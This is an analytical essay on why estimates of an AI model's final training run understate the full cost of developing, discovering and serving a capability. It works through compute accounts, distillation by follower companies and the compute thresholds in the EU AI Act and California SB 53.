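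The same reasoning gives a rule for dividing a budget. If cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10^*r* times as much inference, total compute is lowest when

> training compute = r × lifetime inference compute

At *r* = 1 training and inference get equal shares, and at *r* = 2 training gets two thirds of the total. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* also argues that developers should spend similar amounts on each. The argument requires a constant exchange rate between the two, but Epoch AI notes elsewhere that the trade-off works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, more inference helps very little, so no amount of sampling would make a tiny model match a leading one.

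In MIRI's example, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. The first figure is 14 times the second, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude (the page gives 1.4). The difference in FLOP used to run the models is probably smaller. If they followed the 20-token rule, the model with less training would have about a third as many parameters, and the factor of 14 would fall to 4.5. The models may also differ in how well their developers trained them to reason, so the example doesn't measure the exchange rate precisely.

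OpenAI's o3 shows more clearly how a score can depend on spending. ARC Prize, which runs a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, reported in December 2024 that a preview version of o3 scored 75.7 percent at about $20 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, which would cost roughly $3,400 per puzzle at the same price, it made about half as many errors and scored 87.5 percent. Both tests used the same model, so an estimate of its training cost can't explain the difference in scores.

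Training a model to reason can shift a much larger share of the cost. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that a model trained with reasoning techniques needs about a tenth of the pre-training to reach a given performance. As an illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with these techniques would match $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older post-training. The estimate is rough and varies between benchmarks.

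Only part of the $180 million is a saving. Reasoning models usually write many more tokens per answer, which moves some of the cost to whoever runs the model. Spending on experiments also rose. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

### Sampling in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, the text already exists, and the chips process thousands of tokens of it at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its attempts one token at a time before the developer's software can score them and update the parameters. Writing them is ordinary inference, with all its problems of low utilisation. Attempts also vary in length, so some chips may sit idle while the longest ones finish. If the model writes *G* tokens and the update uses a fraction *f* of them once,

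> sampling ≈ 2NG FLOP
>
> updates ≈ 6NfG FLOP

The fraction is often below 1, since developers may drop tasks where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Sampling takes up a much larger share of the chip time than of the FLOP. The last column below assumes 5 percent utilisation in sampling and 30 percent in updates.

| Share of tokens used in updates | Sampling's share of FLOP | Sampling's share of GPU-hours |
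|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 67% |
| 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 57% | 89% |

An analyst who applied the 6*ND* rule to the tokens used in updates would leave out everything in the two right-hand columns, which in the first row is a quarter of the FLOP and two thirds of the chip time. Denain and Wu allow for slow sampling by assuming lower utilisation for reinforcement learning (the average in the first row is 13 percent), but their method still needs a FLOP count that includes sampling. The formulas also leave out the cost of running the software environments and any model that grades the attempts.

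This matters more for developers that do more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took only 8 percent of the GPU-hours in Olmo 3's final runs, so leaving out two thirds of it would lower the total by about 5 percent. The share may be far larger at leading companies. According to Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, most language models used to take 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train. The article also cites an estimate that developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, a pace that couldn't last much more than a year. Two tenfold increases would make post-training as large as pre-training.

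Sampling gives developers another reason to keep models small, because each sampled token takes 2*N* FLOP, the same as a token served to a user. Epoch AI says reinforcement learning is harder to scale on larger models partly because they cost more to run in training environments. It also suggests that OpenAI may have kept GPT-5 small to make it cheaper to serve, but is less sure of this, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then taught a small one to imitate it.

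*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) estimates the training and inference costs of models that learned to translate through reinforcement learning. It tests them on about 18,100 pairs of sentences, with and without written reasoning. Reasoning during training raised the training cost and improved the translations only marginally. Reasoning during inference made the largest difference to cost, and in one comparison it lowered the score by just over one percentage point. The best model used reasoning in both stages, so the extra tokens weren't always wasted. But whoever runs such a model pays for the reasoning on every translation, and the paper predicts that the total will exceed the training cost fairly quickly.

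### Whether serving or research dominates

*Inference economics of language models* puts the cumulative cost of inference at about the cost of training or higher. In company accounts, research takes most of the computing. These findings are compatible because the paper compares inference with training a model, while the accounts compare it with all R&D compute. The figures below combine Epoch AI's spending breakdowns with Denain and Wu's estimates of final runs, scaled to periods of the same length, and the fraction Downing reports for 2026.

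| Company and period | Serving ÷ final runs | Serving ÷ R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | unknown | 0.66 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | unknown | under 0.5 |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | about 1.6 | 0.27 |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | about 0.7 | 0.05 |

Research cost more than serving in every row. But OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving as on the final runs of its released models, so adding lifetime serving to a training-run estimate would have greatly increased it. Z.ai, which had few paying customers relative to its research budget, spent less on serving than on the final runs.

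The ratio of serving to R&D compute doesn't move in one direction. OpenAI's rose to about 0.57 in 2025, if its payments to Microsoft are a fair guide and "cost of revenue" is taken to mean serving. Anthropic's seems to have fallen between 2025 and early 2026, even though its revenue grew many times over, but the size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures come from different sources. Rapid growth in customers doesn't guarantee that serving will overtake research, because a company can spend the extra revenue on more research.

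The accounts also leave out some spending on serving models. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's $1.8 billion for inference in 2024 presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that counting this would add around 25 percent to OpenAI's total compute, and at most 50 percent. Adding 25 percent to OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024 would raise the ratio of serving to research from 0.36 to 0.70, and adding 50 percent would make the two about equal.

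Anthropic's accounts may be more complete than OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the computing when cloud companies sell access to its models, and records all of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue from such sales and didn't pay for the computing. However, the article on frontier labs adds about 25 percent to Anthropic's compute for third-party serving too, so it isn't clear how much of that serving Anthropic's own totals already include. Comparing the two companies' ratios directly is therefore risky.

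When anyone can download a model, the developer's accounts can omit most of the cost of running it. Other companies and individuals run DeepSeek's and Meta's open models on their own chips, and nobody has a complete count of the tokens these models process. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and lists running open models among the likely uses of the rest.

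Recent growth figures are indirect evidence of a shift towards serving models. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Newer chips are better suited to this kind of inference, so each unit of compute can serve more tokens. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. Neither finding shows how companies divide their chips between serving and development, and a developer can use the same capacity to sample for reinforcement learning.

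Accounts divide computing by purpose, not by type of work, such as training or inference. Suppose a company uses a third of its compute to serve customers and two thirds for research, and half of the research compute goes to sampling, synthetic data, evaluations and agents. Its accounts would list most of its compute as research, but two thirds of the total would be inference, since both serving customers and that half of the research involve running models.

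## How the omissions distort estimates of what a capability requires

An accurate estimate of what the final training run cost can still mislead, because people use it to answer different questions. They may want to know the cost of repeating an existing training recipe, of discovering that recipe, or of offering the resulting capability to millions of customers. The final run can be most of the cost of repeating the recipe, but it is often a small part of the cost of discovering it or of serving customers.

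### Repeating, discovering and offering a capability

| Cost | Repeating a known recipe | Discovering the recipe | Offering the capability at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | yes | yes | already paid |
| Experiments and failed runs | a few checks | all of them | no |
| Research shared between models | no | a share | no |
| Data | whatever isn't public | yes, including rejected data | licences for content used in answers |
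| Research staff | a small team | yes | few |
| Hardware failures and idle chips | during the run | during the run and the experiments | spare capacity for busy hours |
| Inference | sampling in the final run | also sampling in experiments, and research agents | serving customers |

Olmo 3 is the clearest example of how much more it costs to develop a model than to reproduce it, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and training records. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and the whole project took 8.34 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, someone following the published recipe would pay about $3 million for computing. Developing it cost the institute about $17 million, plus the cost of staff and the computing that generated training data.

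DeepSeek published a detailed report on DeepSeek-V3, but not its training data or full code. Interconnects argues that if it had released those too, the published cost could have been taken at face value. Without them, anyone reproducing the model still had to rebuild the dataset and work out some of the engineering. Interconnects guesses that V3's pre-training experiments took two to four times as much compute as the final run. If so, the experiments and the final run together cost $17 million to $28 million at the GPU rental price DeepSeek assumed, not counting the earlier models that V3 built on.

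Post-training can involve even more trials. The team behind Tülu 3, an earlier Allen Institute project, fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe, according to Interconnects, but an estimate of the final training run would include only one of them.

Even without the recipe, it helps to know that something works. Soon after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, Interconnects predicted that many teams would build the same thing for a tenth of the cost. That was a forecast, not a measurement, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If a developer keeps trying until one attempt succeeds,

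> expected cost = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

If each attempt at a capability has a one in four chance of success, a developer should expect to pay for four attempts on average to get one success. If a competitor's success shows which approach to take and raises the chance to nine in ten, the average falls to about 1.1. The final training run costs the same in both cases, so an estimate that counts only that run doesn't include the difference.

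Offering the capability at scale is a separate cost. Suppose 100 million people each use 20,000 tokens a day from a model of V3's size. Every 22 days, serving them would take as much compute as V3's pre-training did. At 10 percent utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, this would require more than 17,000 chips and cost about $300 million a year. V3's final training run used 2,048 chips and cost $5.6 million. A company could therefore afford to train such a model and still be unable to offer it widely.

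Running a company that does all of this costs even more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's expenses for 2025 totaled $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for inference. The remaining $2.9 billion went to staff and other expenses, which can't be estimated by multiplying the cost of a single final training run.

### Errors of level and errors of trend

Let *s* be the final run's share of the total cost. Then

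> total cost = cost of the final run ÷ s

If the final run's share of the total cost, *s*, is always a quarter, then counting only the final run makes every estimate much too low, but the growth rate and the ranking of models by cost are still correct.

Comparing only the cost of final runs can rank projects in the wrong order when *s*, the final run's share of total project cost, differs between developers. If a final run costs $50 million and its share is one half, the whole project costs $100 million. A project whose final run costs $40 million looks cheaper, but if that run's share is one tenth, the whole project costs $400 million.

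Growth rates fail when *s* changes over time. In general,

> yearly growth of the total = yearly growth of the final run × (starting share ÷ ending share)^(1/years)

Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 per year. If that rate held while the run's share of total development cost fell from one third to one tenth over four years, the total would grow by a factor of 2.4 × (3.33)^(1/4), or about 3.2, per year.

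| Year | Final run | Share of total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 33% | $300 million |
| 1 | $240 million | 25% | $970 million |
| 2 | $580 million | 18% | $3.2 billion |
| 3 | $1.4 billion | 14% | $10.2 billion |
| 4 | $3.3 billion | 10% | $33 billion |

The final run becomes 33 times as expensive and the total 111 times. An analyst who correctly measured the final run's share of the total in year 0 and assumed it would stay constant would expect a total of about $10 billion in year 4, less than a third of the true figure. If the share instead rose from one tenth to one third, the total would grow by a factor of only 1.8 per year, and the same assumption would lead to an overestimate.

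No published series shows which of these is happening. The closest is the pair of studies on the OLMo models, where the final runs' share fell from about two thirds to 18 percent. But both studies cover the same small non-profit, and the later one included more stages of training. It would be even more misleading to compare the old estimate for single models, a median multiplier of 2.2, with OpenAI's company-wide multiplier of 10.4, because the two multipliers measure different things. The share would appear to fall from 45 percent to 10 percent.

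Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot from inside the company. Publishing these figures regularly would make it possible to track *s* if they separated final runs from other research.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

An estimate based only on final training runs would show OpenAI's development costs falling in 2025, when they rose. The company had historically used about 100 times as much training compute for each new whole-numbered generation of GPT. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern because its final run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. But OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Based on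 the company's research payments to Microsoft, the actual figure for 2025 may have been above $10 billion.

So anyone tracking OpenAI's flagship models by their final runs would have seen the resources fall, while the research budget roughly doubled.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for additional compute. With the new reasoning techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and post-training was still small enough to triple cheaply. Applying the techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive than on a smaller model, and post-training data that OpenAI didn't have yet. OpenAI had little time to run the experiments or get the data because competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. If this is right, the final run was small partly because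 of limits on experiments and data, both of which a training-run estimate leaves out.

The spending figures cover the whole company, including video models and research for later releases, so they don't prove that GPT-5 itself cost more to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it probably did, which still seems reasonable.

The episode was also short. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than four times the figure for GPT-4.5. The GPT-4.5 figure assumes that its cluster ran at 30 percent utilisation, and uses the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges for the cluster's size and running time. The upward trend would therefore have shown in a long series of final training runs, but a forecast based only on the 2025 models would have missed it.

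### Algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a final run needs to reach a fixed level of performance. By this measure, in Epoch AI's illustration, reasoning techniques cut the cost of a given level of performance about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

That factor is correct for a developer that already knows how to use the techniques, but it leaves out the cost of finding them. If the experiments behind them cost $900 million, the company that discovered the techniques would pay $922 million for its first model, more than four times the cost of the old method. At a saving of $180 million per model, it would break even after five models of this size. A follower that learned the techniques from published papers would save most of the $180 million on its first model.

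The $900 million figure is invented, because OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on this line of research. The example shows why a measured gain in training efficiency doesn't imply an equal fall in the cost of progress. Some of the gain may come from increasingly expensive experiments. If each new tenfold saving takes a larger research budget than the last, final runs for a fixed capability will keep getting cheaper while the next improvement becomes harder to produce.

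Spending on data can look like algorithmic progress in the same way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model that improved from 45 to 68 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data. The fine-tuning used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. Models had previously needed around 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on the test. The small model's gain came from data generated by another model, and training that other model took far more compute than the fine-tuning did.

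Epoch AI raises the related question of whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model trained mainly to generate data for it. Leaving out the larger model's compute makes the small model look extraordinarily efficient. If the larger model had no other use, it makes sense to count its compute, but most large models have other uses, and their compute is then shared across all of them, like that of any other research.

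### Forecasts from compute budgets

Some forecasts estimate the size of a company's next model from how much compute the company will buy. This requires *s*, along with the share of compute used to serve customers and the number of models the company will train.

OpenAI's president has said that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If a third of that serves customers and final training runs take a tenth of the rest, as they did in 2024, the year's final runs would cost about $3.3 billion in total. At 30 percent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, that pays for 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for GPT-6 Astra alone, which is reasonable for a year with several models. A forecaster who put the whole $50 billion into one run would get 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 15 times the total for all the year's final runs on these assumptions.

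Figures for growth in capacity are just as easy to misuse. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts internally that capacity will reach the "low double digits" in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will have grown 2.5 times per year. Final training runs would grow at the same rate only if OpenAI kept dividing its capacity in the same way, but it changed that division in 2025.

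Even compute records for final runs can mislead a forecaster interested in the best models. The compute of the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, which would be about 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The models with the largest runs weren't always the best. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than 3 times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat its competitors.

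A low share also means that final runs can grow suddenly. If they take only a tenth of a company's R&D compute, the company could in principle make them several times larger by postponing experiments, without buying any chips. The upper limit is ten times, which the company may not reach because its chips may be in different places or too poorly connected for one large run. A forecast based on the past growth of final runs would miss this possibility, while one based on the total budget would at least show that the chips exist.

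### Followers and distillation

When a company behind the frontier matches last year's best model with a much cheaper final run, the cost of that run is close to the cost of repeating a known result, while the leader also had to pay for discovering how to achieve it. People often overlook this difference and conclude that the leaders wasted their money. Even the costs of the two final runs aren't comparable if the follower trained a year later with better methods and cheaper chips.

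Followers do save money by learning from leading developers. According to Denain and Wu, followers read papers and hear rumours, train on data from leading models, study those models' behaviour for clues about how developers built them, or just learn that an approach can work. Training on a stronger model's output is called distillation, an ordinary technique that leading developers use to make smaller versions of their own models.

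In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic says that the three companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities at a fraction of the time and cost of developing them. It doesn't specify the fraction, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

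By a rough calculation, the data, at least, were cheap. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. If each produced 5,000 tokens, the total was 65 billion tokens, which would cost just under $1 million at $15 per million, the price of Grok 4's output. That is 0.7 percent of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. The same money would buy about 3,600 expert answers at $270 each. Claude's answers aren't perfect substitutes for an expert's, and running thousands of false accounts also costs money, but an expert's answer costs thousands of times as much.

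Distillation of this kind mostly replaces expert data and the experiments needed to find a good post-training recipe. The follower still has to pre-train a model, so the estimated cost of its training run hardly changes even though its total cost falls. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what the follower spent, because another company has paid for much of what the estimate omits. But a developer with no stronger model to learn from would have to pay those omitted costs itself, so the estimate is a worse guide to what the same capability would cost that developer.

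The saving also depends on how much distillation the leading companies allow. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. A 99 percent cut would reduce a campaign like MiniMax's from 13 million exchanges to 130,000. Followers could still learn from papers and open models, so the cost of catching up would rise by much less than a hundredfold.

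### Testing the catch-up argument

Denain and Wu reason that if the catch-up argument is right, a company that can skip experiments should use a larger share of its R&D compute for final runs than a frontier company does. MiniMax's share was 22.6 percent and OpenAI's was 9.6 percent, which fits the prediction. Z.ai's share, 12.3 percent, doesn't clearly fit. Because the error bars on all three figures are wide, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

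The MiniMax result is weaker than it looks because the high share depends on a rough estimate for one video generator, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu treat the distillation campaign against Claude as consistent with that share. But Claude produces text, so any saving from distillation should appear in MiniMax's language models rather than in Hailuo 02.

Z.ai may have learned from American models as well. Denain and Wu cite a finding by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. They put little weight on it, since the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web. In October 2026, Anthropic said that Zhipu, its name for Z.ai, had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. If that is true, Z.ai is a follower that distilled and still had a low final-run share. However, the spending data end in June 2025, and the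 distillation may have come later.

The final training run's share of a company's spending isn't a good test of the argument that followers can skip experiments. Suppose a frontier company spends $10 million on a final run and $90 million on experiments, a share of 10 percent. If a follower skipped half the experiments and saved the money, its share would be about 18 percent. If it spent the money on new experiments instead, its share would be 10 percent again, even though it got more for the same budget. A fast-growing company also spends heavily on models it hasn't released yet, which lowers its share for reasons unrelated to catching up.

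Absolute spending is more informative. OpenAI's R&D compute cost 35 times as much as MiniMax's and 23 times as much as Z.ai's in the periods Denain and Wu compare. Neither Chinese company matched OpenAI's best models, and both offered fewer products, so the ratios overstate the saving on any one capability. But the catch-up argument predicts large differences in total spending, and measuring them requires no assumption about final runs.

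Followers also get a capability later. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities by October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A follower's low cost is therefore the cost of having a capability half a year late, and a company that needs it first has to spend more.

### What legal thresholds count

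Some AI laws apply to models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Lawmakers use training compute as a rough measure of capability, so they have to decide which computing counts toward the limit.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model matches the capabilities of the most advanced models, and may therefore pose systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the presumption is wrong. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If the training data include synthetic data that isn't public, the provider must count the compute used to generate it as well as the compute used in the final run. This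 covers discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

California's law, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The definition doesn't mention synthetic data or experiments.

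| Compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, with rejected samples | not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | need not count | not mentioned |
| Exploratory research and discarded experiments | need not count | not mentioned |
| Evaluations | need not count | not mentioned |
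| Training a larger model for distillation | need not count | not mentioned |
| Training reward models | need not count | not mentioned |

The Commission leaves out exploratory research because it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That distinction was workable in July 2025 but is harder to apply now that AI agents run experiments, draw conclusions from them and change the next training run themselves.

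The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model exceeds the European compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 37 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A larger model with 100 billion active parameters generated 5 trillion of those tokens. If the developer kept half of the larger model's output, generating all of it took 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total of 6.4 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth, generation alone took 10²⁵ FLOP, and the total is above the threshold. On a literal reading of the rule, publishing the synthetic data would reduce the count to 4.4 × 10²⁴. The larger model's own training doesn't count in any of these cases, even if it took 10²⁶ FLOP.

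The same rule seems to cover answers that a follower collects from a competitor's model. The follower can't know how much compute those answers took, but it would usually be trivial. Even if the model behind the 16 million exchanges with Claude had 100 billion active parameters, generating 5,000 tokens for each would have taken only 1.6 × 10²² FLOP. Distillation therefore adds little to the compute counted toward a threshold, although it may account for much of the follower's capabilities.

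Providers may choose how to estimate their compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate within 30 percent. They can calculate it from the number of chips, how long the chips ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, or from the model's parameters and training tokens. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of such estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a model near the threshold could fall above or below it depending on the method. They suggest that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean.

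The Commission's choices affect smaller developers too. It treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and for this lower threshold it counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's model normally becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

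Neither law tries to measure what a model cost to develop. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included a cost test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, based on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. At 30 percent utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs $187 million, so the cost test would have made no difference at first. If chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the cost would fall below $100 million in about a year and a half, and the bill would no longer cover models just over the FLOP threshold. SB 53 uses money only to identify large developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

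### The case for the narrow figure

Counting only the final run has practical advantages over a wider count. A developer can estimate the compute before it starts training, and a regulator can know the figure before the model's release. Erben and colleagues also point out that outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, could check the figure without seeing confidential information. The final run is one large job in a known place, but to count experiments, an auditor would have to decide which of thousands of jobs of every size belonged to which model.

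Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting the compute used to update the model's parameters and the compute used to produce training inputs specific to the model's current state. Their example of the second is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP of search, while training on the move took only 10¹¹ FLOP. Counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. For the same reason, their rule would include sampling in reinforcement learning. It would exclude the compute used to produce standard datasets that a developer could reuse for other models, which makes it narrower than the Commission's rule on synthetic data.

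The compute used in a final training run is also easy to compare between models. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, which Interconnects compares with 30.8 million for Meta's Llama 3 405B on chips of the same generation. The elevenfold difference is good evidence that DeepSeek trained more efficiently. Nobody could compare total development costs this way, because the two companies haven't published them on a common basis.

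A legal threshold can be useful without counting all the compute used to develop a model, as long as it picks out the models that deserve scrutiny. If legislators added experiments to the count, they would also have to raise the threshold. V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold. Adding experiments at two to four times that amount would bring V3's total to between 1.0 and 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at or above the threshold, without any change in what the model can do.

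Changes in efficiency are a bigger problem for thresholds than the missing costs. If reasoning techniques cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 10, a capability that used to take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 5 × 10²⁴ and drops below the European threshold. Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available in less than a year, partly because open models that run on a personal computer are less than a year behind the frontier. A fixed threshold will therefore cover the first company to reach a capability but miss many of those that follow. Erben and colleagues accept this, and recommend using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time instead of a fixed level of capability, which requires regular updates. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that. It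 must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer, and both criteria favour a narrow count.

For a developer copying an existing model with access to its full recipe, the cost of the final training run is close to the marginal cost, the extra cost of producing one more model of that kind. Without the full recipe, it is a lower limit. A government estimating how many groups could soon reproduce a published model should start from the cost of the final run and add an allowance for data and a few failed attempts. It should start from company budgets if it wants to know what building a national competitor to OpenAI would take.

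### Adding every cost to one model

Adding every omitted cost back to a training-run estimate can produce an error as large as the one it was meant to correct. In the 2024 comparison, OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, of which about $480 million went to final runs for at least five models or families: GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the o-series and Sora Turbo. Charging the other $4.5 billion in full to each of them would give a combined cost of about $23 billion, more than four times what OpenAI spent.

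The costs assigned to all of a company's models, including cancelled ones and those still in development, can't exceed the company's total costs. A reader can therefore check an estimate for one model by seeing whether it leaves enough of that total for the others.

Some of the omitted costs also overlap, so adding each one separately would count part of the spending twice. Including the cost of serving customers in a model's development cost makes a popular model look harder to build than an identical one that nobody uses.

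Interconnects estimates that running DeepSeek for a year cost around $500 million, perhaps more. That is about 90 times the published figure for V3, and both numbers may be about right. The published figure is the price of renting compute for a training run, while the $500 million is the cost of running a company that can design such runs. The full cost of V3 lies somewhere in between, depending on how much of DeepSeek's other work that year is counted toward it.
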